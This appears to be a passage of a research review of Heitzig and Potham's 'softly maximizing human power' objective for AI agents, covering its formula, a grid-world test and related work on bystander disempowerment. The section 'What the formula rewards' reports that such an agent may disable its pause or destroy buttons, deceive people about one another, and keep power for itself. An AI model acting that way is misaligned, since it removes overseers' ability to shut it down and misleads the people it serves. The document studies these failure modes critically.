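The probabilities depend on how the agent expects people to behave. In the 2025 model, a person partly follows habit and partly chooses sensibly but with mistakes. The person also expects the agent to take the worst action that its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham assume this pessimism because it gives the agent a reason to make commitments, not because they claim people are this pessimistic. If the butler labels its buttons and has to obey the labels, the person no longer has to guess, and the butler gains from that without knowing which drink the person wants.

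### Adding up power over people and time

Let X be the sum in the table, which is roughly the number of goals a person can reach. The agent's score for one moment is

U = −(Σ 1/X)^η,

where the sum runs over all people and η is 1.1 in the experiment. The score is always negative and rises towards zero as people gain power.

The fractions 1/X give more weight to people with little power. Suppose two people can each reach three goals. If the agent takes one goal away from the first person, that person's 1/X rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the second person would have to reach six goals in total to make up for it. If a person can reach only two goals and loses one, no gain for another person who can already reach at least two can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to protect a person's last binary choice.

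The protection holds only when a single person gains at another's expense. With three people who have two options each, the fractions add up to 1.5. If the agent leaves one person with only one option and gives the other two five options each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so the agent's score improves. In a large population, small gains for many people could outweigh a severe loss for one.

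The agent adds up its scores over all later steps, counting each step slightly less than the one before, and averages the totals over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The exponent η makes it avoid trading power now for power later. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that one person has 1 bit today and 2 tomorrow, while another has 2 today and 1 tomorrow. The scores add up to −1.457. If both have 1 bit today and 2 bits tomorrow, the total is −1.467, so the agent slightly prefers the first case. With η = 1, both totals would be −1.5.

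### Which requirements fix the formula

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham called their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". Their follow-up derives more of the formula from explicit requirements. For one person's power, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that these requirements lead to the logarithm of a sum of powers:

1. The measure treats all goals alike, rises with the chance of reaching any of them, and ignores unreachable goals. A goal that is equally reachable in two situations doesn't affect which of them gives more power. The measure must then be a function of a sum with one term per goal.
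2. Shifting some of the chance from a less reachable goal to a more reachable one increases power. Each term must then grow faster than the chance itself.
3. Reducing all chances by the same factor doesn't change which of two situations gives more power. Each term must then be a power of the chance, with an exponent above 1.
4. The power in two independent situations adds up. If a person can choose between tea and coffee, and also between an open and a closed window, they have four combinations and 1 + 1 = 2 bits. This requires the logarithm.

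The requirements don't determine the value of ζ, but the 2026 paper argues that 2 is a natural choice. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that they made a pragmatic choice in modeling how the chance of reaching a goal depends on the next step, using the simplest formula that met their conditions.

The requirement to treat all goals alike is open to dispute because it counts getting tea the same as getting medical treatment, though it spares the agent from judging what is important. The 2025 supplement considers weighting goals by how plausible they are, but someone would then have to choose the weights, and the metric is supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

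### How the agent chooses

If the agent always took the action with the best total, it would be a maximizer. Instead, it uses

probability of an action ∝ (−Q)^(−β),

where Q is the expected total after the action, always negative, and β is 5 in the experiment. For three actions with totals of −1, −1.2 and −2, the probabilities are 70%, 28% and 2%. This is what "softly maximizing" means in the title. Heitzig and Potham give two reasons for it. The agent can explore and improve its world model, and it is less likely to drive an aspect of power that the metric misses to an extreme. For the second reason, they cite the work of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on incomplete proxies.

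In a small task without cycles, the agent can calculate everything backwards from the end, as the aspiration-based planners do. For larger tasks, the paper proposes learning in two phases. The agent first learns how each person would act for each possible goal. With these predictions fixed, it then learns people's power and its own policy together. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge but are less sure of the second, because the agent's policy affects people's power, which in turn determines the policy.

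The method was tested in one small grid world, where a simulated person wants to reach a square behind a locked door but can't open the door. The robot doesn't know this goal and treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, though nobody had rewarded it for any of these steps.

Opening a door for someone is an easy case, because it increases the person's options and harms nobody. With only one person in the grid, the experiment couldn't test how the agent divides power among people. Five successes are also a small sample. A robot that failed in a third of runs would still succeed five times in a row 13% of the time.

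### What the formula rewards

Heitzig and Potham also worked out by hand what the agent would do in simple situations. Some of the results are what a user would probably want. The agent limits the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. For a fairly careful person (a rationality parameter of 3), the best number is 19. If a patient person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the agent also asks for confirmation twice before acting, which raises the chance of the right result from 90% to about 99.9%.

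Other results are less welcome. In one example, the agent can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses the agent and one that destroys it. With the agent's help, a person can reach about 100 goals. If the person would press each button 1% of the time, the agent enables the pause button but never the destroy button. If the chance of pressing the destroy button falls to 0.1%, the agent enables it only if the person could reach at least 92 goals without help. An agent that considers itself very useful may disable both buttons.

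The agent may also deceive people. For example, suppose two people each decide whether to cooperate. If they predict each other correctly, one reaches their goal for certain and the other with probability 1/3. If the agent makes each believe that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. The fractions 1/X add up to 10 in the honest case and about 3.6 in the deceptive one. The agent prefers the lower sum, so it prefers to deceive.

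Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. But someone the agent has misled about a neighbour has arguably lost some power, and the formula doesn't count that loss. They suggest penalizing the gap between what people expect each other to do and what they actually do.

### The rule against maximizing

In 2024, the group's central hypothesis was that an agent must never maximize a function of the state or course of the world. Human power is such a function, but the 2025 paper cautiously concludes that soft maximization of human power may be safer than pursuing a reward set from outside. Its main text doesn't discuss this conflict. The paper also doesn't compare the new agent with an aspiration-based one, and its reference list includes none of the group's work on aspirations.

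The soft choice makes extreme behaviour less certain. If one action's total is twice as bad as another's, the agent takes the better one 32 times as often, but it never fully excludes any action. The supplement describes boxes of switches, some of which destroy the world, and notes that a softly maximizing agent would flip one of those with some small probability. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the agent could plan as if it would make many mistakes, but make fewer when it acts. This would make its planning more careful, but its actual choices would be closer to a maximizer's.

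A soft maximizer also has no point at which it has done enough. With one person, a single later step and the values from the experiment, the agent prefers an action that leaves the person with four goals to one that leaves them with two by odds of 2^5.5, or about 45 to 1. It prefers 2,000 goals to 1,000 by the same odds, because its policy is required to stay the same when all probabilities change in the same way. An aspiration-based agent with a target of 1,000 would have no reason to prefer 2,000.

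By the standard Heitzig applied in 2024, the new agent probably counts as an optimizer. In the discussion of *My lab’s small AI safety agenda*, he wrote that quantilizers optimize "a certain 'regularized' reward function". The same is true of the soft choice. Its probabilities are the ones that maximize

average of −log(−Q) + (1/β) × entropy of the choice.

The group's rule lets the agent maximize the entropy but not the other term, which measures the future of the world. The version for neural networks in the 2025 supplement goes further by assuming, during training, that the agent will take the best action in the next state, so only the final choice is soft.

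The agenda's warning about power is also hard to reconcile with one of the worked examples. In that example, each box contains some switches with labels that people can read, and more whose labels only the agent can read. Handing over the second kind would take time and wouldn't help anyone, so the agent hands over only the first kind and ends up with more power than the people it serves.

There is still a good argument for the change. The group had given up utility functions because people disagree about values and can't write them down. People with power can pursue their own values, so the design depends less on agreement about them. But the agent needs a list of possible goals, a model of how people behave and a decision about who counts as a person. An error in any of these would affect everything the agent does, because nothing else limits how much power it tries to create.

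### Could human power be the target?

Setting a target for human power would restore the limit. The obvious way to do this is to treat power as another evaluation metric and require, for example, that each person keep at least their present power on average. The 2025 paper doesn't discuss this, and the 2024 algorithms can't handle such a target without changes.

Their guarantee works because a mixture of two policies has an expected Total between those of the two policies. But a mixture can leave a person with less power than either policy would. A butler that always makes tea, or one that always makes coffee, leaves the person with 0 bits of power. A butler that tosses a coin between the two at serving time leaves the person with −1 bit, because neither drink is certain.

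One way around this would be to calculate power as if the agent followed a fixed default policy from then on. Each state would then have one fixed value for each person, and the proof would apply again. But the measure would ignore how the agent's own later behaviour increases or reduces people's power. Each person would also need a separate metric, and the algorithm of Dima and colleagues needs one more reference policy than there are metrics, so the approach would be manageable for a household of four but not for a town.

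It may be simpler to keep the aspiration for the task and use the loss of human power as a risk score. The butler would still have to serve 100 to 150 ml of tea, but it would favour ways of doing so that leave people's options intact. This wouldn't require a guarantee about human power, and the agent would have no reason to keep increasing that power. The score would still depend on the same list of goals and model of behaviour.

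### Helping one person at another's expense

The clearest experimental objection to making human power an agent's goal is that the agent may disempower people it isn't trying to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work, even though the assistant isn't trying to hinder them.

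Researchers tested this in grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes to clear or block the way. The assistant learned to maximize the user's empowerment, here meaning how strongly the user's actions influence the later state of the grid. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions.

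These figures measure how often bystanders lost something, not how much, because any decrease counts. The rate also varied considerably with the assistant's objective in the same layouts, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues' result is a reason to count everyone, but it doesn't show that this is enough, because they didn't test an objective that includes the bystander, as Heitzig and Potham's formula does. The example of the three people above suggests that a bystander could still lose out if enough others gain.

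Counting everyone also raises the question of who belongs to the population. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems in very large settings, as with other approaches to alignment. They also worry that a training error could produce a convenient but wrong world model, especially of how people behave. An agent that overestimates how well people understand its buttons would also overestimate how much power it had given them. The paper calls for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

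### The programme in late 2026

Heitzig presented the 2025 paper that October in an online series on guaranteed safe AI, as announced in *GSAI Seminar October 2025* (Lummis, 2025). He also invited applications for an AI Safety Camp project on safety through empowerment. His call refers to the 2025 paper, so he probably meant the round that ran from January to April 2026 (*AI Safety Camp 11*).

The available software is the code for the locked-door experiment, with instructions for repeating the five runs. The 2026 paper revises the theory by taking the model of human behaviour as given, instead of deriving it from pessimistic expectations, and by adding a parameter for how strongly the agent avoids uncertain prospects. Heitzig and Potham want to explore whether an agent that knows nothing about people's actual goals can be both useful and safe. They leave the tests, and methods for estimating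 power in larger environments, to a companion paper.
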